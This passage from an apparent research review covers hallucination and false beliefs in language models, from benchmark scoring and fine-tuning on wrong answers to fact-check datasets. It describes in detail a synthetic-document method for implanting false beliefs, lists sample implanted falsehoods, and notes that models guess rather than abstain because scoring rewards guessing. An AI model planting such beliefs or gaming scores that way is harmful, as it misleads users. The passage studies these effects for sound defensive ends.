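If base models guess, later training should stop them. Kalai and colleagues blame its limited success on how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for an abstention, though possibly less than for an answer with invented details.

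Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. With a confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering at 90% confidence then earns 0.6 points on average, while answering at 60% confidence loses 0.6.

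In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple safeguard, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have dropped it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every error penalty. (With no penalty, the models chose between their two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

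This is good evidence that the scoring rule changes which methods look worthwhile. It is harder to establish that benchmarks are why hallucinations persist, because nobody has trained the same model under both kinds of scoring and compared the results. The argument is also a reason not to rely on post-training as developers now practise it. If they select models by accuracy, post-training may be teaching models to guess when it is supposed to teach them to abstain.

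### A few hundred wrong answers

Late training looks more promising in Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* They fine-tuned two copies of a model, one on questions with right answers and the other on questions with wrong answers. To choose between the options in a multiple-choice test, they scored each answer $a$ to a question $q$ by

$$\log p_{+}(a \mid q) - \log p_{-}(a \mid q),$$

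where $p_{+}$ comes from the copy trained on right answers and $p_{-}$ from the copy trained on wrong ones.

One of the questions asks which substance is a compound, and the options include table salt (correct) and salt water. Suppose the first copy slightly prefers salt water, with log-probabilities of −2.0 for salt water and −2.2 for table salt. The second copy, which has learned what wrong answers look like, gives −1.5 and −3.0. The combined scores are −0.5 for salt water and 0.8 for table salt, so the pair picks the right answer. (These figures are invented.)

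The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
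| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the gain came early and suddenly. With Mistral-7B on ARC, going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points with only eight more updates to the model. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. A few hundred wrong answers thus helped more than all 6,615 right ones. The right answers were hardly needed, since the untuned model worked almost as well in place of the first copy.

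Hamdan and Yuret argue that the model must already have had the facts needed for the test, because a few hundred wrong answers cannot contain them. The probabilities they measured fit this argument. Training on right answers made the right answers more likely but barely reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers made wrong answers much more likely and right ones less likely, although the copy of the model trained this way never saw a right answer during fine-tuning.

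The second copy may instead have learned how the test's writers word their wrong options. As described earlier, classifiers can often pick out the true answer on TruthfulQA from the options alone, and Hamdan and Yuret do not report checking for this. On ARC, such wording could explain at most part of the gain. Right answers alone gave 66% and adding wrong options from the same question gave 81%, but the method still reached about 70% with unrelated text from HellaSwag in place of those options. Both tests are also multiple-choice, and a pair of models scored this way cannot easily write text.

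Training the second copy on wrong answers made it more likely to produce falsehoods, as unmarked wrong answers in a pretraining corpus would. The benefit came from subtracting that copy's probabilities.

### Fine-tuning on what the model already believes

If the facts are already in the model, the most accurate material may not be the best for fine-tuning. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests this with long answers, namely biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers compared Wikipedia text with text the model wrote itself. They split each document into single claims, removed some of them, and had another model join the rest into a new document for fine-tuning. If no claims were left, they used a refusal instead, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the person.

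The researchers removed claims with one of two filters. The external filter kept only claims that the Wikipedia article supported. The internal filter kept claims that a probe on the model's activations classed as true. The researchers treat the probe's output as the model's own belief. The table shows the share of correct claims when a fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote about new subjects.

| Fine-tuning data | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
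|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia, unfiltered | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Model's own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Model's own text, external filter | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

Training a model on its own text with the internal filter gave the best result for all three subjects and all three models tested, though its lead over the external filter ranged from 0.1 to 7.9 points. The internally filtered text was less accurate than the externally filtered text, yet models trained on it were more truthful. The researchers attribute this to unfamiliar facts, which, even when true, train a model to assert things it does not know. Consistent with this explanation, the internal filter generally helped most on rare subjects.

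Some of the improvement came from the model making fewer claims. On biographies, keeping claims at random produced about half of the total gain. The untuned model made 63 claims per biography, of which roughly 19 were correct. After the best fine-tuning, it made between 10 and 11, of which about 8 were correct, and it declined to answer 29% of the time. It made far fewer false claims, but also less than half as many correct ones. On plot summaries, by contrast, correct claims rose from about one per answer to between five and six when the model did answer.

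The word "belief" also overstates how independent the internal filter is. The researchers trained the probe on labels from the external filter, using 151 to 250 subjects set aside for this, so the standard of truth still came from Wikipedia. But the method needs trusted text for only a few hundred subjects instead of thousands. It may need even less, since a Mistral model fine-tuned only on plots was correct in 68.6% of its claims about people, not far below the 76.6% it reached after training on biographies.

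These experiments examine gaps in knowledge and don't test popular misconceptions. A probe might well classify a widely repeated myth as true, and the internal filter would then keep it. It is also unknown whether models can use the improved answers elsewhere, which the attempted repairs in the capitals game failed to achieve.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) agree in *PretrainRL* that cleaning the corpus would miss the cause, but they think post-training comes too late. They trace false answers to "low-probability truth" and "high-probability falsehood", and argue that an uneven corpus produces both even if every document is accurate. Suppose a corpus states 1,000 times more often that brand A's shoes are red than that brand B's are blue. A model can get a low loss by associating "shoes are" with "red" and ignoring the brand. It then calls brand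 B's shoes red, although no document contains that claim. The model has learned $P(\text{object} \mid \text{relation})$ instead of $P(\text{object} \mid \text{subject}, \text{relation})$.

Deleting false text cannot help here because there is none. Liu and colleagues propose to push down the popular wrong answers first, so that the rare correct ones have room to rise. The method has three steps:

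1. Ask the base model each question and collect its most probable answers with beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once. Discard the correct answer, then list the 20 wrong answers that the model favours most for each type of question, such as questions about directors or capitals.
2. For each question, draw five wrong answers from the list and pair each with the correct one.
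3. Train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, and add the ordinary next-token loss.

For a question $x$ with correct answer $o_w$ and wrong answer $o_l$, the combined loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_l \mid x)}\right) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{next\ token}}.$$

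Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are fixed weights. The first part depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce this part by making the wrong answer less likely without making the correct one more likely. The next-token loss is added to raise the probability of the correct answer.

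Despite the name, the experiments use continued pretraining of finished base models. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, and on a second set built from the Wikidata knowledge base.

| Model | Questions | Before | Next-token loss only | Preference loss only | Both (PretrainRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PopQA | 13.1% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 37.7% |
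| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 16.3% | 38.5% | 13.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama3-8B | PopQA | 23.7% | 13.4% | 15.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Wikidata | 20.7% | 37.4% | 33.8% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Wikidata | 24.0% | 31.5% | 38.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama3-8B | Wikidata | 27.6% | 53.2% | 54.4% | 64.7% |

The combination did best every time. It also improved with scale, and on PopQA the larger Qwen3-14B rose from 19.4% to 63.4%. The choice of wrong answers also mattered. When Liu and colleagues used wrong answers that were common in the dataset, instead of those the model tended to give, Qwen3-4B reached only 24.8% on PopQA. Hamdan and Yuret similarly found that models learned the most from plausible wrong answers.

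The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues trained on the questions in these datasets and describe no separate test set, so the scores seem to show how well each model memorised answers it had just seen. The methods can still be compared, since all of them had the same facts to learn. Training the Qwen models on the correct answers with the ordinary loss, which amounts to upsampling rare facts, achieved about 69% of the PopQA gain, and the wrong answers accounted for the rest.

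These results also give only weak support for acting before post-training. Liu and colleagues applied the same method to the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B, and its PopQA accuracy rose by 22.5 points, compared with 24.6 for the base model. The method barely changed the base model's MMLU score but lowered its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 71.8% to 66.1%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the BBH score was 4.0%.

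With PretrainRL, developers don't have to search the corpus for false documents, but they need a trusted answer to every question. Wikidata can supply such answers for capitals, directors and birthplaces, but it has no similar entries for many misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

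## Does a warning label stop a model from believing the text?

Later training can only correct a false belief after it forms. Developers who keep labelled falsehoods in a corpus hope that the labels will stop such beliefs from forming. The training loss does not guarantee this, because it trains the model to produce the false sentence along with its label. A model trained on many copies of the travel blogger's sentence, each marked as false, might associate the sentence with unreliable writers, or it might come to believe that the Orvane Tower is the tallest building in the country.

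Experiments on this question seem to conflict. Warnings did little to stop a model from learning plausible falsehoods, although the model could recognise the warnings when asked. But tags that had proved reliable earlier in training changed how much a model learned from the text after them.

### Measuring belief

An implanted belief is a false claim that a model asserts and acts on because its training documents state it. A direct question is a poor test of this because a model can give a false answer and not use it anywhere else, as the capitals game showed. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) therefore uses three measures of how deep a belief goes. One of the paper's examples is the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

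Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that do not mention it. The researchers ask the model for a program to control a smart oven, or for the temperature safety rules in a commercial bakery. They also ask for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on the claim only through how long an oven lasts. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judges whether each answer better fits the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discard ambiguous answers.

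Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge. In one test, the researchers tell the model that its recent training included something false and ask it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they give it a passage containing the claim and ask what is wrong with the passage. They also have a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

The test of internal representation trains a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applies it to the implanted claim. The belief passes if the probe classifies 450 °F as true and 350 °F as false. A stricter version implants 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model, then checks whether any direction in the activations separates false statements from true ones, including on subjects left out of the probe's training.

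A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. The researchers put a persuasive case for the false claim in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). The model then used the claim in its tasks, and the ordinary probe classed most such claims as true, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Slocum and colleagues had more success with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on a large number of invented documents that all treat the false claim as true. It has four steps:

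1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that could appear in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, and finally criticises and revises them. The main experiments use 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
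3. Put a short tag in front of every document, mask it in the loss, and add 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Train a chat model on the mixture with LoRA and the next-token loss.

The main experiments use Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The training works like continued pretraining, except that it starts from an already post-trained model. Half of all the documents support one falsehood, a far larger share than in a normal corpus. Smaller amounts also worked, and belief typically emerged at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens.

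The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, and grouped them by how plausible they were.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
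| Blatant falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Most beliefs in the first three classes passed the tests of generality and robustness. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. Its reasoning sometimes included the common advice of 350 °F, but it still answered 450 °F.

Implanted beliefs were less stable when the claim was blatantly false. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted well how successful the implanting was, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures.

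The strict probe could still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements. It failed only on the most plausible claims, namely all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference does not prove disbelief. For instance, their synthetic documents contain unusually many words that express surprise, and the probe may have responded to that.

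### Disclaimers and pretence

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the method still worked when the documents were clearly marked as false. They were interested in future models that might notice on their own that documents are false, but the experiment also tests the effect of labelling.

In one version, every document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and had been added to the training data to make models believe something false. In another, a longer preamble also summarised the false story and identified its untrue parts. The researchers also tried labelling each document as a fake from "Makebelievistan".

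The disclaimers weakened belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on the other classes. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it cited the disclaimer and identified the contents as false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model either doesn't make this judgement during training or makes it and learns the claim anyway.

Two other results fit this. The original Llama model rated many of the unlabelled documents as obviously machine-written, yet still learned from them. In a separate test, the researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document fine-tuning, and the method was no less effective.

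An instruction to pretend did prevent belief. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations in which an assistant repeated the false claims. The system prompt listed the claims as false and instructed the model to act as if they were true. When the researchers removed this prompt for testing, the model no longer asserted the claims. The table summarises the variants.

| Training text | Signal that the claims are false | Effect on belief |
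|---|---|---|
| Documents | One-sentence disclaimer | Weaker for blatant falsehoods only |
| Documents | Disclaimer that also identifies the false parts | Weaker for blatant falsehoods only |
| Documents | Summary of the false story, with an instruction to pretend | Prevented for blatant falsehoods; substantially weaker on one test for the rest |
| Conversations | Disclaimer in the question or the answer | Weaker for blatant falsehoods only |
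| Conversations | System prompt with the false story and an instruction to pretend | Prevented for all classes |

Disclaimers failed in conversations too, so the format alone does not explain the last result. The instruction to pretend had some effect in documents and worked completely in conversations. Slocum and colleagues think the instruction directs the changes from training to a role-playing part of the model and leaves the model's ordinary, truthful behaviour unchanged.

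A simpler possible explanation is that when the system prompt already contains the false story, the model can predict the assistant's answers by copying from the prompt, so it may store less of the story in its parameters. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the story and didn't prevent belief. But the table has no row for conversations whose system prompt sets out the false story without asking the model to pretend. Testing this would help show how much the instruction to pretend contributes.

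This method would be difficult to use in pretraining because web pages are not conversations, and a base model has no settled role as a truthful assistant that it could distinguish from pretending. The closest equivalent, an instruction to pretend at the top of a document, only partly worked.

### Tags with a track record

The effect of a disclaimer depends on what the model already understands by words such as "false". A tag could also acquire a meaning during training if the text after it is repeatedly right or repeatedly wrong. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a tag affects what a model learns from new text.

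They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, or aliases. They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open base model, in two stages. The first stage contained two kinds of text, each in separate documents:

- Definitions, which linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each began with one of two tags, which were also random strings.
- Questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (queen).

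Definitions after one tag always agreed with the answers, while definitions after the other never did. For example, an alias defined as Socrates might come with answers about somebody else. The model could therefore learn which tag was reliable.

The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags, and no questions. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it was true of the person named in the definition. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, and it predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well. The tag had changed how much the model used a statement later, and the case for labelling depends on that effect.

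The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training has taught the model something about what to learn. One possible explanation concerns gradients, which show how a change in each parameter would affect the loss. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for a definition and $g_q$ the gradient for a question about the same alias. A small training step on the definition, with step size $\eta$, changes the loss on the question by approximately

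$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, g_d \cdot g_q.$$

The more closely the gradients for a definition and its question point in the same direction, the more training on the definition helps the model answer the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients after the first stage, before the model had seen the new definitions, and found that they were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag.

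The tag seems to have its effect when the model learns the definition, rather than being remembered and used to discount the claim later. In the standard set-up, a linear probe on the model's activations during a question could not identify which tag had introduced the alias.

The effect is limited. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small, and the differences only became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. Unreliable definitions also still affected the model. In the first stage, they left it slightly worse at answering new questions than having no definition did. In one test, which asked for the name behind an alias, definitions with a new tag led to better results than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

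The effect also faded as the researchers increased the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. General performance fell too, so they could not isolate the cause. Pretraining uses large batches, but it is unclear whether the effect would also fade with a vast and varied corpus.

A usually reliable source can also mislead a model. When the tags were right only half the time, they had no effect on the model. When they were 95% predictive, the model learned more from the reliable tag's occasional false definitions than from the unreliable tag's occasional correct ones, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions. This supports the earlier concern about source tags and errors in respected newspapers.

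In a smaller experiment, the researchers skipped the first stage and used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned "is" statements better than "is not" statements when tested on the name behind an alias, but not when tested on facts about the person's life, such as the country they lived in. So even a plain denial next to the claim had a limited effect.

### When sources disagree

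*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used named sources instead of random strings. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 base model on two conflicting descriptions of each, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no source, each agreeing with one of the two. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

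When TechNews had been right about all 40, the model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time. It did so 100% of the time when TechNews had been right about 90% of them, and 92% of the time when TechNews had been right about 75%. When TechNews had been right about only 50%, so that neither source was better, the model gave its version 60% of the time.

These results are much stronger than those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but the test was easier because the model only had to recall a description. When the researchers asked it to behave as the more reliable source had described, early results were inconclusive. In their other experiments too, models were better at recalling a description than at acting on it. The test of generality is designed to detect this difference.

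By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of a source made almost no difference. They rewrote their synthetic documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model believed the false claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief slightly on some tests.

The two findings are compatible. All the synthetic documents gave the same account, so the model had no competing version to learn. The chatbot descriptions contradicted each other, and only the source indicated which was right. The newspaper and novel biographies discussed earlier, where style did affect what the model learned, also contained conflicting facts.

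### Tagged beliefs that leak

Conditional pretraining assumes that a model can learn a claim that follows a tag without asserting it when the tag is absent. The short tag used in synthetic document fine-tuning shows that this assumption can fail. Slocum and colleagues added the tag because models trained without it kept mentioning the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to believe a false story about a drug's approval might bring up the drug when asked about careers in health policy. The masked tag and the added web pages greatly reduced these mentions, but the model still asserted the false claim when asked about the subject without the tag in the prompt.

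Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, had more success in making a belief depend on a tag. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents that each began with a masked tag containing the false fact. They tried three learning rates, which set the size of each update. With the tag, the model reached the same level of belief at all three rates within 64 updates. Without the tag, belief stayed at its original level only at the lowest rate, $6 \times 10^{-5}$. At two and four times that rate, the model believed the false fact even without the tag.

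A tag can therefore limit a false belief to tagged text, but not reliably. To find out whether the belief has spread further, a developer would have to test the model on prompts without the tag. The training loss may not reveal this, because a model can predict tagged documents well whether or not the belief has spread.

### Why the results differ

Masking the tag (leaving it out of the loss) does not explain why the results differ. Slocum et al. and Sutradhar and Roger both masked it, but only Sutradhar and Roger kept the belief conditional on the tag. When Slocum et al. included the tag in the loss, belief became somewhat weaker on some tests. This result justifies comparing masked and unmasked labels directly, but it doesn't show that unmasked labels work.

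A more promising explanation is how much the label helps the model predict other text. In the disclaimer experiments, every synthetic document carried the same kind of warning. The 40,000 web pages, which had no warning, were ordinary pages on other subjects, so they could teach the model to stop mentioning cakes but not what the right oven temperature was. In the experiments on reliable tags, the questions and answers repeatedly showed which tag to trust.

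A deliberately simple model shows why this could matter. Suppose that the log-odds of a false claim are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w + v\,c,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the warning is present and 0 if it is not. The number $w$ represents what the model believes in general, and $v$ represents what it has learned to say only after the warning. If every training document on the subject carries the warning, each update raises $w$ and $v$ by the same amount, because nothing in the data separates them.

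A plausible claim might start with $w = -2$ and $v = 0$, a probability of 12%. Training continues until the log-odds after the warning reach 4, or 98%. The increase of 6 is split evenly between $w$ and $v$, so $w$ ends at 1, and the model gives the claim a probability of 73% when there is no warning. A blatant falsehood might start at $w = -10$. It needs an increase of 14 to reach 98%, so $w$ ends at −3 and the probability without the warning is only about 5%. Removing the warning therefore makes the model reject the blatant falsehood but still favor the plausible claim, much as Slocum and colleagues found.

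If the corpus also contains accurate documents on the same subject without a warning, training on them lowers $w$, while training on the labelled documents raises $w + v$. With $w = -4$ and $v = 8$, the claim has a probability of 98% after the warning and 2% without it. A real model has billions of parameters and need not divide its learning evenly, and this simple version doesn't explain the effect of the learning rate or of pretending. But it suggests that a label works better when the corpus also contains unlabelled, accurate text about the same claim.

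The number of documents may also matter. If a label only slows learning, training on 40,000 documents could hide its effect, since models already believed the more plausible falsehoods at 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger's main training mixture had fewer than 500 documents per fact on average, which may have helped contain the beliefs. A disclaimer might be more useful against a rumour that appears a few hundred times in a corpus, but that would need to be tested separately.

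The two groups of experiments also measured different outcomes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured whether a model learns more from text with one tag than from text with another, while Slocum and colleagues measured whether it ends up favouring the false claim over the true one. A label could reduce learning enough to show a slight effect on the first measure without changing the answer a user receives.

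Nearly all of this evidence comes from further training of already pretrained models. The main exception among the experiments on reliability is a toy version of implicit meta-learning, in which Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model with Pythia-70M's design from scratch on lists of numbers and found a weak but statistically significant effect. The special token that Allen-Zhu and Li put in front of useful biographies also worked in pretraining from scratch, but it separated useful text from junk, not true claims from false ones.

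The experiments with disclaimers are therefore a poor guide to what a label would do in a corpus where accurate pages outnumber the labelled ones. They are stronger evidence against relying on a warning alone when the same falsehood appears many times and the corpus contains little else about it, as is often the case with obscure rumours. Model immunization avoids part of the problem because its corrections give the model a true answer to learn, but its tests did not measure belief as thoroughly as the disclaimer experiments did. A warning in the prompt is different because the model can take it into account while answering.

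## How labelled falsehoods and corrections can be collected at scale

Labels seem to work better when the corpus also contains accurate text about the same claim, so developers who keep labelled falsehoods also need corrections for them. Fact-checkers have published false claims with their corrections for about thirty years, and researchers have built similar datasets from Wikipedia edits and scientific abstracts. Together these provide enough examples for fine-tuning, but only a tiny part of the number needed to fill a fixed percentage of a pretraining corpus.

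### Fact-checking archives

A fact-check states a claim, sets out the evidence and gives a verdict. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) gathers almost every English fact-check from organisations that follow one of two professional codes. The collection covers 118,112 claims checked by 39 organisations. The reports were published between 1995 and 2025 and average 537 words.

Multilingual collections are about twice as large. MultiClaim contains about 204,000 claims in 97 languages (Panchendrarajan, Míguez and Zubiaga, 2025, *MultiClaimNet*). Duke University's Fact-Check Insights covered more than 240,000 claims by mid-2024 (Ryan, 2024, *Researchers mine Fact-Check Insights data to explore many facets of misinfo*). The largest collection that Altuncu and colleagues list has 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages. The collections overlap too much for their totals to be added together.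 *Lost in translation* (2023) notes that there is no central archive and that more fact-checkers work in English than in other languages.

Many of these collections rely on ClaimReview, a format that Google and the Duke Reporters' Lab created in 2015, according to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025). Publishers add a few lines of code to a fact-check to record the claim, who made it and the verdict, so a program can read them without interpreting the article. Google stopped supporting the format in its search results in 2025, so publishers now have less reason to add the code. beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview* reports that Google's search tool for fact-checks will continue.

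The number of fact-checking projects is also falling. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in June 2026, about 4% fewer than a year earlier. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped.

Fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false, so most of their verdicts are "false". In the French data of *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), about 96% of the verdicts from the news agency AFP are "false". A model trained on such an archive could learn to reject every claim. The same tendency may have inflated the rejection scores in the immunization experiment. Anyone building a training set from such an archive therefore has to find true claims elsewhere and present them in the same format.

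### Claim datasets

Researchers have built other datasets to train fact-checking programs. LIAR contains about 12,800 short political statements with ratings from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For FEVER, annotators wrote about 185,000 claims by rewording or altering Wikipedia sentences, then recorded whether Wikipedia supported each claim, refuted it or had too little information to decide.

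VitaminC builds pairs of claims and evidence from Wikipedia's edit history. If an editor changes a death toll from 50 to 60, for example, the old sentence refutes the claim that more than 55 people died, and the new one supports it. The dataset has over 400,000 such pairs, drawn from more than 100,000 revisions and some synthetic ones. The revisions resemble correction pairs, but an edit may reflect a change in the world instead of fixing an error.

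The medical sets are narrower. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) lists several that compare claims with scientific articles. SciFact takes its claims from experts, HealthVer from search results, Check-COVID from health news and CoVERT from tweets. All four are in English, and the review lists their subject as COVID-19. Their labels record whether a particular article supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

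Short claims also lose their context. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) examined many such datasets and found that over half of the claims may be impossible to judge without looking up evidence. A sentence such as "the new bill will double the cost" means little unless the reader knows which bill. If the training text contains only that sentence and the word "false", a model can memorise the verdict but cannot learn why the claim is false.

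### From a claim to a training document

To turn this material into training text, a builder has to find claims and evidence, assign verdicts, obtain corrections, remove duplicates, check a sample by hand and record where everything came from.

Finding claims in existing archives mostly takes programming. Altuncu and colleagues wrote a separate scraper for each website and ran them for about three weeks. They collected about 140,000 reports, which yielded 118,112 checked claims after cleaning. Three organisations are missing, including Reuters, which blocks scrapers, and *The Washington Post*, which has a paywall. Some websites did not mark the claim, so the researchers took it from the page's title or description. This is risky because a headline may give the correction instead of the claim. One example is "No, HAARP can't create floods", which refers to an American research station that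 studies the upper atmosphere. A program that treated this headline as the claim would label a true sentence false.

People have to monitor the news to find new claims, though software can help. *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026), by the British charity Full Fact, reports that 13 of 15 organisations said the charity's tools had greatly sped up this work. The organisations lost the tools in 2025 after Google cut its funding.

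A published fact-check contains its evidence, but a program checking a new claim has to search for evidence, and the results are more reliable if the search is narrow. Homeland Security News Wire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers* describes a system that considers only claims less than 24 hours old and only news outlets chosen by the user, because tools without a time limit had failed. Many older claims cannot be settled even after a search, and a dataset builder should discard them.

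Verdicts are hard to standardise because each organisation words them differently. Altuncu and colleagues reduced them to six categories. They sorted 68 common verdicts by hand, covering 72,309 fact-checks, and trained a classifier to categorise the remaining 45,803, which was 84.9% accurate in testing. At that rate it would mislabel about 6,900 fact-checks, or 6% of the collection, though the researchers also reviewed its 1,564 least confident decisions. The true number could be higher, because the classifier was trained on fact-checks with clear verdicts and then applied to those without.

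Corrections are hard to obtain largely because of copyright. A ClaimReview record may label a claim "incorrect" without giving the right answer, which is in the fact-checking article. Altuncu and colleagues left the full articles out of their public dataset to avoid infringing copyright, so a dataset builder would have to scrape them again or buy a licence. Summaries are a shorter alternative. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) describes a collection of about 19,000 AFP articles in 23 languages with summaries written by the fact-checkers. A language model could summarise other articles, but it might introduce errors.

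Duplicates are common because many organisations check the same rumour. Panchendrarajan and colleagues matched each claim in MultiClaim with its closest neighbour in meaning and asked language models whether the two were the same. Even the three models that agreed most often gave the same answer only 77–80% of the time, so they kept only the matches that all three accepted. These matches placed 85,300 claims in 30,900 groups. Keeping one claim from each group would reduce the collection from 204,000 claims to about 150,000. A looser rule would find more duplicates but also merge different claims, giving some falsehoods the wrong correction. About half of the groups include more than one language, and those repeats may be worth keeping so that a model trained on them sees the correction in each language.

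Checking a sample by hand takes about the same effort whatever the size of the archive. If 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen records are correct, the estimate of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. However, 1,000 records spread evenly over 95 languages would leave only ten or eleven per language, too few to notice a serious problem in one of them.

Recording provenance takes little work if it starts early. A ClaimReview extract, Hugging Face's *DataCommons Fact Checked claims*, stores the reviewer's name, the web address, the rating and the dates of the claim and the review. If a publisher later withdraws a fact-check, a builder needs these details to find the training documents that depend on it.

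### How much a 5% dose would take

Applied to a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the minimum dose of 5% that Raza and colleagues recommend for fine-tuning gives

$$0.05 \times 15 \times 10^{12} = 7.5 \times 10^{11},$$

or 750 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 750 million fact-checks. (The English reports are shorter than this on average, so the real number would be higher.)

The collection of 264,487 fact-checks would provide about 0.26 billion tokens, or 0.0018% of the corpus. Reaching 5% of the corpus would mean repeating every fact-check about 2,800 times. Repeating each one 100 times would supply only 3.5% of the tokens needed, and the rest would have to be synthetic. New reporting cannot make up the difference, since the 39 English-language organisations publish just over 20,000 fact-checks in their busiest years.

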